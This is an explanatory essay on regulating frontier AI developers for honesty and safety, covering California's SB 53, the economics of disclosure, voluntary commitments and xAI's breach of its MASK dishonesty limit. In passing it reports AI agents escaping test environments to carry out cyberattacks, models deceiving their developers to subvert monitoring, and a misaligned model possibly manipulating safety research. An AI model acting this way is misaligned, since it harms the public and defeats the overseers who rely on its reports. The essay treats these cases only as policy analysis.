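# Regulating AI developers for honesty and safety: what oversight can do and why failures persist

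## What counts as honest conduct by an AI developer?

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models. It acts honestly when it makes accurate claims about its models, keeps its published safety promises, and does not hide facts it has a duty to disclose. For a long time, only concern for their reputation and general commercial law held developers to these standards. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union then turned parts of these standards into specific legal duties, the first of which became enforceable in 2026.

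The new duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a company can count it before the model exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the law applies only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

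### What the company knows, and who relies on its word

A frontier developer knows much that outsiders cannot observe. Its staff chose the training methods, and they have all the safety test results, including any unpublished ones, and the logs of whatever went wrong. They also work with models that the public has not seen. The gap in knowledge is widest for internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model inside the company, including before or without public release.

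In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sorted the missing information into four categories: what the internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards surround them, and how the company governs their use. They want developers to answer fairly basic questions, such as whether a model usually works unsteered for seconds or for days, what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. Outsiders can experiment with a public chatbot, but for an unreleased model they often have only the company's word.

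Customers rely on a developer's word when deciding what to trust a model with, and officials rely on it when deciding whether a risk calls for action. Both use the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that the company's own board members and safety staff also need assurance about how coworkers use its internal models. A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a developer's claims or practices, can reduce this dependence, but auditors still need the company to give them access.

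A developer can keep secrets without being dishonest. Disclosure can reveal a company's methods to competitors or help attackers get around its safeguards, and SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents for such reasons. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The description matters because readers would not know anything was missing if the developer left out the same facts without saying so.

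### Claims, promises and events

AI developers make claims about what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and how safe it is to use. On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Such a claim is true or false on the day the company makes it, and the company usually holds the evidence that would show which.

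A developer also makes promises about its own conduct, such as running certain tests before a release or holding a model back if the tests go badly. The main document containing these promises is the safety framework, a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Other promises are looser, such as the self-regulatory accord that technology leaders signed at the White House in late September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Nobody can check when a promise is signed whether it will be kept. A promise is dishonest from the start if the signatory never meant to keep it, but far more often the problem arises later, when keeping it turns out to be expensive.

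Honesty also applies to events such as accidents, security breaches, and misbehavior by a model. Unlike with claims and promises, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about until the developer speaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported cases in which their AI agents escaped a testing environment and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Part of the controversy was about timing, since some security incidents had not been disclosed until then, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

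Whether silence about an event breaks a duty depends on how the law defines the event. The term in US state laws is "critical safety incident". Under SB 53 it covers four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behavior), or tampering with them or theft of them, if death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
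- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A developer that does not report an alarming event that meets none of these tests has not broken SB 53's reporting rule, though it may have broken another law.

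### Lies, half-truths and mistakes

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its safeguards stop a model from helping someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the safeguards fail twice. The company lies if it announces that they held in all ten tests, knowing that they didn't. If it announces that they held "in eight separate tests", it tells a selective truth, because the statement is accurate but misleads the reader. It makes a misleading omission if its system card describes its safety testing at length but never mentions pathogens. If the company had promised in its safety framework to withhold any model that failed such a test, it breaks that promise by releasing the model, even if the system card accurately reports both failures. And if it reports ten passes because a bug in the scoring software counted the two failures as refusals, it makes an honest error.

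The lie and the bug leave the public with the same false belief, but the law treats them differently, largely because a penalty can deter a choice much more easily than a mistake. The law distinguishes between them mainly through three ideas.

Knowledge is the oldest of the three tests. To prove fraud in an American court, a plaintiff generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Consumer-protection law is stricter, and a business can be liable for deceiving customers even if it didn't intend to. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable person who relied on it. Two failed pathogen tests would be material, while a wrong entry in the list of languages a model supports rarely would be. Good faith means that the speaker believed the statement and was not trying to mislead.

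SB 53 combines all three. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The word "misleading" covers selective truths. But the ban exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. A statement must meet both conditions to be exempt. The liar fails the good-faith condition. An executive who sincerely believed in the ten passes but ignored an engineer's warning about the scoring software could well fail the reasonableness condition. A company that had checked the software with ordinary care and still missed the bug would be exempt.

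The exemption covers only statements. SB 53 separately requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and neither duty has a written good-faith exception. So a large developer that inadvertently breaks its framework still violates the law. The developer's knowledge does matter for incident reporting, because the ordinary 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

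Dividing failures into deliberate and accidental ones is more useful for explaining why they persist than the finer legal division. A deliberate failure is a breach or false statement that someone in the company chose or knowingly allowed. An accidental failure is a breach, false statement or harm that nobody intended. Accidental failures can still be blameworthy. The case of the careless executive above counts as accidental, even if a court would penalize the company.

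It can be hard to classify a company's false statement as deliberate or accidental, because different employees know different things. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give the example of a spokesperson who says something that she believes but other staff know to be false. They note that we might well say the company lied, even though she did not. By the definition used here, the failure is deliberate if a colleague who knew the truth also knew what she was going to say and let her say it, and accidental if the engineers who knew the truth did not know she was speaking. Someone watching the press conference could not tell whether the failure was deliberate.

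### Whether the model itself tells the truth

The spokesperson is a side point in *Truthful AI*. Its actual subject is the truthfulness of AI systems, which is a separate matter from the honesty of the companies that build them. Evans and colleagues were writing when GPT-3, a text generator that often repeated popular misconceptions, was among the best systems available. They expected later systems to talk with millions of people, and they proposed holding those systems to explicit standards. Their starting point is a pair of definitions, in which S is any statement:

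$$\text{Truthful}: \quad \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest}: \quad \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

A system is truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues think that requiring honesty alone would be insufficient, though it may seem fairer than requiring truthfulness. It is unclear what it means for a system to believe something, and a developer who wanted a lying system could build one too opaque for anyone to read its beliefs. Also, if training rewards a system both for being honest and for stating some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

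No AI system can be right about everything, so "Truthful AI" proposes that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system of the day to recognize this. SB 53's exemption for developers requires both reasonableness and good faith. The standard for AI systems keeps the test of reasonableness but disregards motive, which makes sense because nobody knows how to examine an AI system's sincerity.

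Two kinds of institution could apply the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release, and would need extensive access and some guarantee that the released system is the one they examined. Adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards, using records of what the system said and in what context. Responsibility for a negligent falsehood would rest with the developer who built the system badly or the person or business that instructed it badly. If someone else had fed the system false information, probably nobody would be at fault. Evans and colleagues worry most about political capture, in which those who judge truth for machines use that position for censorship or propaganda.

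A developer's honesty is separate from its model's truthfulness. A company whose chatbot invents legal citations is behaving honestly if it measures and publishes the error rate, while a company with a highly accurate chatbot is behaving dishonestly if it hides a security breach that it had to report. Under the standard in *Truthful AI*, a system may nearly always decline to answer, and one that never says anything is trivially truthful. But a developer can't always stay silent, because some of its duties require it to disclose information.

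A model's honesty bears on its developer's honesty when the developer vouches for the model. Suppose a developer states in a system card that its model very rarely deceives users. If the model turns out to deceive people often, the claim was false. Whether the developer was dishonest depends on what its staff knew, how they tested the model, and whether they reported the tests fairly.

A developer may also make a false statement because its own model misled it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could manipulate safety research if the company uses it for that work. A developer that unknowingly published the corrupted findings would be making a false statement in good faith. Whether the statement was also reasonable would depend on how thoroughly people had checked the model's work, given that its trustworthiness was in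 doubt.

### Who can act

Definitions of honesty have legal force only within a compliance regime, a set of legal duties and the means to check and enforce them. Several bodies now have such means. US state attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws, and only California's can seek civil penalties for breaches of SB 53's disclosure and honesty rules. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging deceptive safety claims among other things, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and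 in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, Curi reported. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up the same month. The task force has announced that every AI company must give immediate notice of incidents and remedy them.

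## Why not rely on markets and voluntary promises?

Before 2026, a developer that skipped its safety tests or ignored its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Many economists would see nothing wrong with that, because in most markets customers punish bad sellers without a regulator's help, and a company that wants people to trust it has good reason to behave well. Anyone who wants special rules for AI developers has to explain why these incentives would fail.

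### Hidden quality

The usual starting point is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which supposes that the owner of a used car knows whether it is any good and the buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars then sell at the same price, which is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Average quality drops, buyers offer less, more owners withdraw, and the market can shrink to nothing. In Akerlof's example, the value of a car to its owner ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times that amount. At a price $p$, only owners who value their cars at less than $p$ will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $p/2$ to its owner and $3p/4$ to a buyer. Nobody pays $p$ for that, so no cars change hands, although every sale could have left both sides better off.

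Safety testing works the same way, except that a developer chooses how good its product is. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a model if they knew the developer had tested it thoroughly, and 60 if they knew it had not. If half of developers test and customers can't tell which ones do, they pay the average, 80. Testing costs the developer 20.

| | Developer that tests | Developer that skips testing |
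|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot check | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 |
| Customers can check | 100 − 20 = 80 | 60 |

When customers can't check, the careful developer earns 20 less than the careless one. When they can, it earns 20 more.

The first row is not stable, because developers who notice the difference will stop testing. If a share $s$ of developers test, customers pay $60 + 40s$. A developer that tests keeps $40 + 40s$ and one that doesn't keeps $60 + 40s$, so skipping the test earns 20 more whatever other developers do. Eventually nobody tests and every model sells for 60. Customers would have paid 40 extra for a test that costs 20, so each untested model is a loss of 20 that no developer can recover alone. Verification fixes this if it costs the developer less than 20 per model.

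Akerlof concludes that a dishonest seller harms its own customers and also drives honest business out of the market. Similarly, an AI developer that lies about its tests makes it harder for competitors that run real tests to charge for them.

### The unraveling reply

The best economic argument for relying on markets is that good sellers can prove their quality without anyone forcing them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can label a box vaguely or leave it blank but can't lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. If a label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that a box with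 a blank label is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose exactly how many apples are in the box, even when the number is mediocre.

Economists call this unraveling, and Paul Milgrom published a version of it in the same year. In AI, the developer with the best test results would publish them. Customers would then think less of the developers that said nothing, so the best of those would publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst results was silent and customers could infer why. Grossman distinguishes a law against lying from a law that compels disclosure. The argument depends on the first and makes the second seem unnecessary.

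Akerlof and Grossman disagree less than it seems. In the MIT lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) describes their results as rough inverses, since bad products lower the price of good ones in Akerlof's market and good products lower the price of bad ones in Grossman's. The difference depends on whether sellers can credibly disclose quality, and at what cost. Even a modest cost stops some sellers from disclosing. In Autor's example, buyers value a painting at 50% more than its owner does, and an appraisal costs $5,000. Owners who value their paintings at less than $10,000 don't get them appraised, and those paintings don't sell.

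Much therefore depends on whether outsiders can check an AI developer's claims. Grossman's argument covers facts such as the weight of a diamond, but not a doctor's claim, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody could say what would prove it. "Our model is safe" is a claim of that sort. Only someone with access to the test logs, and often to the model, can check a precise claim, such as that the safeguards held in all ten tests. Without such access, a developer with poor results can publish the same claim as one with good results. Customers then learn nothing from whether a developer makes the claim, so the unraveling never begins. Milgrom's later survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), likewise covers only games in which sellers provide verifiable information.

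Grossman's second solution is for products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are easy to see. The seller offers a full warranty, and buyers assume the worst of any seller who won't. This could work for a chatbot that invents legal citations, but it works badly for the catastrophes SB 53 covers. A warranty is worth no more than the company can pay, and most of the victims would not be customers. These events are also so rare that a developer with terrible safeguards could offer the warranty for years without paying a claim.

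Unraveling also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews several theories of why real companies disclose so little. In one, the seller avoids collecting data so that nobody can later demand to see it. An AI developer can easily do this by not running tests that might go badly.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether unraveling happens when none of these obstacles exist. They had 212 students at New York University play 45 rounds of a game in changing, anonymous pairs. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high guess. In theory, everyone with a 2 or above should report their number, and everyone who hears nothing should guess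 1.

Players with a 4 or 5 reported their number more than 97% of the time, and players with a 3 did so 89% of the time, but players with a 2 did so only 41% of the time. Unreported numbers averaged about 1.6, but other players guessed 2.0 on average, so a player with a 2 lost nothing by keeping quiet. Guesses barely improved over the 45 rounds, during which nobody was told the true numbers. In a further experiment that revealed them after each round, play moved toward full disclosure. Showing players how often others had reported each number also helped.

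A bank's purchasing department may ask harder questions than students playing for about $25. However, the bank also gets poor feedback. If a model's safeguards against helping to make pathogens are weak, a customer using it to draft contracts will probably never find out.

### Reputation and fraud law

Akerlof listed private remedies for hidden quality, including guarantees, licensing and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981) modeled this threat in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarizes the model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high to avoid losing the profits they expect from future prices above their costs.

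Using the earlier numbers, suppose a trusted developer nets 80 on each release after paying for tests. If it secretly skips the tests once, it nets 100 on that release. If customers find out, they pay only 60 for its later models. The developer then loses 20 on each, or 200 over ten later releases. If we ignore that later money is worth less than money now, skipping the tests is profitable when the chance of exposure is below 10%.

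Customers will discover within days if a model writes bad code, so its developer has a strong reputational incentive to maintain code quality. They are much less likely to discover that the developer skipped a pathogen test, unless an employee talks or something terrible happens. Frontier developers have famous names and a lot of future revenue to protect, which is a reason to rely on reputation, but a weaker one when a company can expect to keep its secret.

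Fraud and consumer-protection laws add penalties when a company's deception is exposed, and opponents of new legislation rightly say that these laws already apply to AI. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI over its safety claims in the fall of 2026 did not need an AI statute. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok (Common Sense Media, 2026). Laws against deception also provide the ban on lying that Grossman's argument depends on.

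Laws against deception mostly govern what a company says. A developer that runs no tests and doesn't mention testing may not have deceived anyone. Prosecutors also tend to act after a false claim has already misled people. Both gaps matter most for information that customers never thought to ask about.

### Harm to outsiders and the cost of delay

Much of the harm from an AI model falls on people who never bought it. The OECD incident database entry *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) reports that Grok generated more than a million sexualized images, including manipulated pictures of minors. Former employees criticized xAI for weakening its safety measures, which Musk had reportedly encouraged. The people in the pictures had no contract with xAI or subscription to cancel, and the users who made the pictures got what they asked for.

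Even with better information, markets give developers too little reason to protect outsiders, the people who are not their customers. Suppose a test costs 20, protects only outsiders, and does not change what customers will pay for the model. A developer that runs the test loses 20, even if everyone can verify the results. Some customers will pay to protect strangers, but they are unlikely to pay as much as the strangers would pay to protect themselves. The same argument is used to justify regulating pollution, and it is the strongest reason to regulate the most dangerous capabilities, where almost all the potential victims are outsiders.

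Competition adds a problem because testing takes time. Imagine two developers sharing a market worth 100. If they release their models at the same time, each gets 50. If one skips three months of testing and releases first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Suppose each untested release costs both companies 8 through accidents and public distrust of AI.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 22, B 62 |
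| **A skips** | A 62, B 22 | A 34, B 34 |

Each company gains 12 by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with 34 when they could have had 50. Promising each other to test doesn't change the payoffs in the table. A penalty of more than 12 for skipping would make testing the better choice for both. This is why a company can sincerely support a rule requiring both to test, even though it would not test alone.

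Real developers deal with each other repeatedly, and they can cooperate if each can see what the others are doing. Nobody knows how much a three-month lead is worth, and its value surely varies. But developers take competitive pressure seriously enough that some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without such safeguards.

### How voluntary promises have fared

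Governments tried voluntary promises before laws. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained eight commitments from 16 companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their original wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their coauthors.

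The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (Elsewhere the study gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, as it also reports.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. This fits the economic argument, which predicts that companies will publish information that helps them sell their products.

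These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. They have good reasons to keep quiet about the security of model weights, and several signatories hardly develop models. Some high scores are also uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that generate audio or images. The White House had set up no way to check compliance, and the study's most useful finding may be that after more than a year nobody outside the companies could say which promises they had kept.

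AI developers have not become steadily more transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their data, computing power, testing and the effects of their models. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

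The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, added some secretive companies, and collected information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. But scores also fell at companies that appear in both editions, by 29 points at Meta and 14 at OpenAI, and some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

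The three most transparent companies in the ranking sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that companies disclose more when customers demand it. The big American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. For many of the most opaque topics, they do not expect market forces to improve disclosure. Their index and the White House study share two authors and a method, so the two are less independent than they look.

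Developers later made more demanding promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. xAI had signed in Seoul, but it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, Fortune (2025) reported.

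xAI also provides the clearest example of a broken promise, because it had put a number on it. xAI's draft framework (2025) appeared in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. The update took six. When xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out on August 20, it made deployment conditional on a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. This test asks a model the same question neutrally and under pressure to lie, and counts how often the model contradicts what it appears to believe. In one example, the model has to say whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths, first as an ordinary assistant and then as a marketing assistant for the zoo.

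Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for its new programming model. xAI released the model anyway. It argued in the card that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant, though it acknowledged that customers could. The framework made no exception for coding models, and the card does not mention the framework's limit.

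The watchdog site AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site, accused xAI of trying to break its policy quietly. The accusation is only partly fair, because xAI broke its promise to keep within the limit but published the test result that showed the breach. It is not publicly known whether anyone at xAI knowingly allowed this, though it is hard to believe that nobody there remembered a limit set the week before.

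The breach shows that a company could break a precise, public and undemanding promise with little consequence, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. AI Lab Watch's post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, criticizes the limit itself as well as the breach. It argues that a model that lies when told to promote a zoo is trying too hard to please, which has little to do with whether it would pursue harmful goals of its own, and that a 50% limit would be far too lenient even if the test were good.

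Under SB 53, a large developer that exceeded its own limit from January 2026 would be breaking the law as well as a promise. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with the law, kept the same MASK limit. xAI's revised framework (2026), which took effect that June, includes no test or numerical limit in its discussion of loss of control. This is a small example of the wider loosening of safety frameworks.

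### An older industry's promises

AI developers have made voluntary promises for only a few years, but the chemical industry has made them for decades. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical trade association began requiring its members to follow environmental and safety codes called Responsible Care. The program initially had no outside audits, and the association did not expel companies that performed badly.

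In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government. Between 1987 and 1996, members improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work.

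Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so part of the difference may reflect which companies joined. The study is still stronger evidence than anything yet written about AI commitments, because it measured pollution and had a comparison group. That was possible only because the law already required plants to report their emissions. Nobody can make the same comparison for the White House signatories, since no equivalent figures exist for unsafe AI development. The trade association later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors, apparently because of what it had learned from the program's early years.

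### What inspections can achieve

The failure of voluntary promises is a poor argument for regulation if regulation fails too. The best evidence that outside checks can work comes from workplace safety. Inspectors normally go where accidents have happened, so comparing inspected workplaces with others is misleading. But California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, which created an experiment.

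David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business, though a sample of this size could miss small losses.

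The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Both groups were subject to the same safety rules, so it measured the effect of an inspection, not the effect of having rules at all. Even with inspections, more than nine in ten of the expected injuries still happened. Factory inspectors also have advantages that inspectors of AI developers lack. People have learned from decades of accidents what a dangerous machine looks like, and injuries are common enough to count. There are too few frontier AI developers for a similar experiment, and the disasters that worry legislators most have no track record to compare against.

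The result carries over best to duties that an outsider can check in a similar way, such as running a promised test or publishing a system card that matches the company's logs. An inspector can verify both without knowing how to make a model safe.

### Making rules too early

That ignorance is the best remaining argument for waiting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. Laws are slow to change, and a bad requirement can outlast the technology it was written for. If California had copied xAI's MASK limit into law in 2025, every developer would have had to spend effort on a test that may measure the wrong thing. Even the transparency index needed its indicators rewritten after two years. Detailed rules also cost small companies relatively more than large ones, which may protect incumbents.

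This objection is strong against laws that prescribe particular tests or safeguards, but much weaker against laws that require developers to describe their tests accurately and keep their promises, since those duties make sense whichever test turns out to be right. However, such laws don't specify how much testing is enough, so a developer can comply by promising very little.

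## What forms can regulation take?

A law that only requires honesty lets developers do little testing and make few commitments. Lawmakers who want more can require a developer to disclose information, make it follow a written plan, send outsiders to check its records, or forbid it to release a model without permission. Most laws combine several of these instruments. In the earlier example, a developer's safeguards against pathogen requests failed two tests out of ten. One way to compare the instruments is to ask when anyone outside the company would find out under each one.

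### Bans on deception and duties to disclose

The lightest form of regulation is the existing ban on deceptive business practices. It covers a developer that advertises passing ten tests, but poses little legal risk to one that never mentions pathogens.

The ban can even discourage companies from making promises. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that any commitments match what they tell regulators. This is sound advice for a client, since nobody can accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. Lawmakers who want developers to make promises may therefore have to require them.

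Disclosure laws require developers to publish information on particular subjects. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold has to include little more than a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

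A large developer that had tested for pathogens under its framework would now have to report the two failures or lie about them. Anyone can read the report, but SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to compare it with the company's logs, and a developer can still lawfully skip any test that its own framework doesn't require. Late amendments also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Large developers instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

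The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Disclosure rules also give legislators facts they can use to write stricter rules later.

### Rules that require a plan

Regulators usually prescribe either a method, such as which filter a factory must install, or a result, such as a limit on what comes out of its chimney. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examine an alternative, in which the government orders a company to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. American food processors, for example, have to identify and monitor the points where contamination could enter their products. A Massachusetts law required industrial plants to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but did not require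 them to carry out the plans.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best approach depends on two conditions. If companies are so alike that one method suits them all, the government can prescribe that method. If it can measure the result cheaply, it can set a target and let companies decide how to reach it. If neither condition holds, requiring companies to plan may be the best choice, because they know their operations better than a regulator.

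Frontier AI fails the measurement condition badly, because catastrophes are too rare to show whose safeguards work. Whether it meets the other condition, that one method can suit every developer, is less clear. The few frontier developers work in broadly similar ways, probably more so than food processors do. But their methods change within months, so a method that suited them all when a bill passed could be outdated by the time the law took effect.

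SB 53 therefore requires large developers to publish a plan, called a safety framework, that describes how they approach ten subjects, including the capability levels they treat as dangerous, their safeguards, the security of their model weights, their response to incidents, and their internal use of models. Unlike the Massachusetts plants, they must then comply with their plan. They must also review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

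Breaking a promise is thus a violation, and California's attorney general can seek penalties for it. But a developer that promised in its framework only to "consider" test results could still release a model that had failed a pathogen test. Coglianese and Lazer recognize that planning works best where a company's interests overlap with the public's, and that elsewhere the regulator has to be able to tell a serious plan from paperwork. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

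A government can reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to issue such requirements for what it calls safety frameworks. Developers would still write their own plans, but a plan that fell below the minimum would be illegal.

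### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois set a deadline of 72 hours. Business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts even within 15 days, but SB 53 lets developers amend their reports. The public can also report incidents in California, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymized totals every year, starting on January 1, 2027.

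How much such a rule reveals depends on how it defines an incident. California's amendments narrowed SB 53 so that stolen weights or loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. The FRONTIER Act would count both even if no one is hurt. Neither definition covers the two failed pathogen tests, because a failed test is a warning about something that hasn't happened yet. When a developer hides an event that does count, the agency will find out only if someone else reports it.

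Employees are the people most likely to report a problem at an AI developer. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. Opponents called these protections unnecessary because California already protected employees who report illegal acts. Their objection has some force, because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, so the older law would also protect an employee who reported that. But only the new protection covers employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

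Whistleblower protection is the best of the lighter forms of regulation against a deliberate lie, because a lie about test results usually requires several people to keep quiet. It does nothing about a scoring bug that no employee has noticed. California's law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overheard a damaging conversation would have to rely on older laws. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, which left outside testers and auditors unprotected. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a whistleblower who sues and wins can get only a court order and attorneys' fees. The order may restore the whistleblower's job, but these remedies are small compared with the risk to their career.

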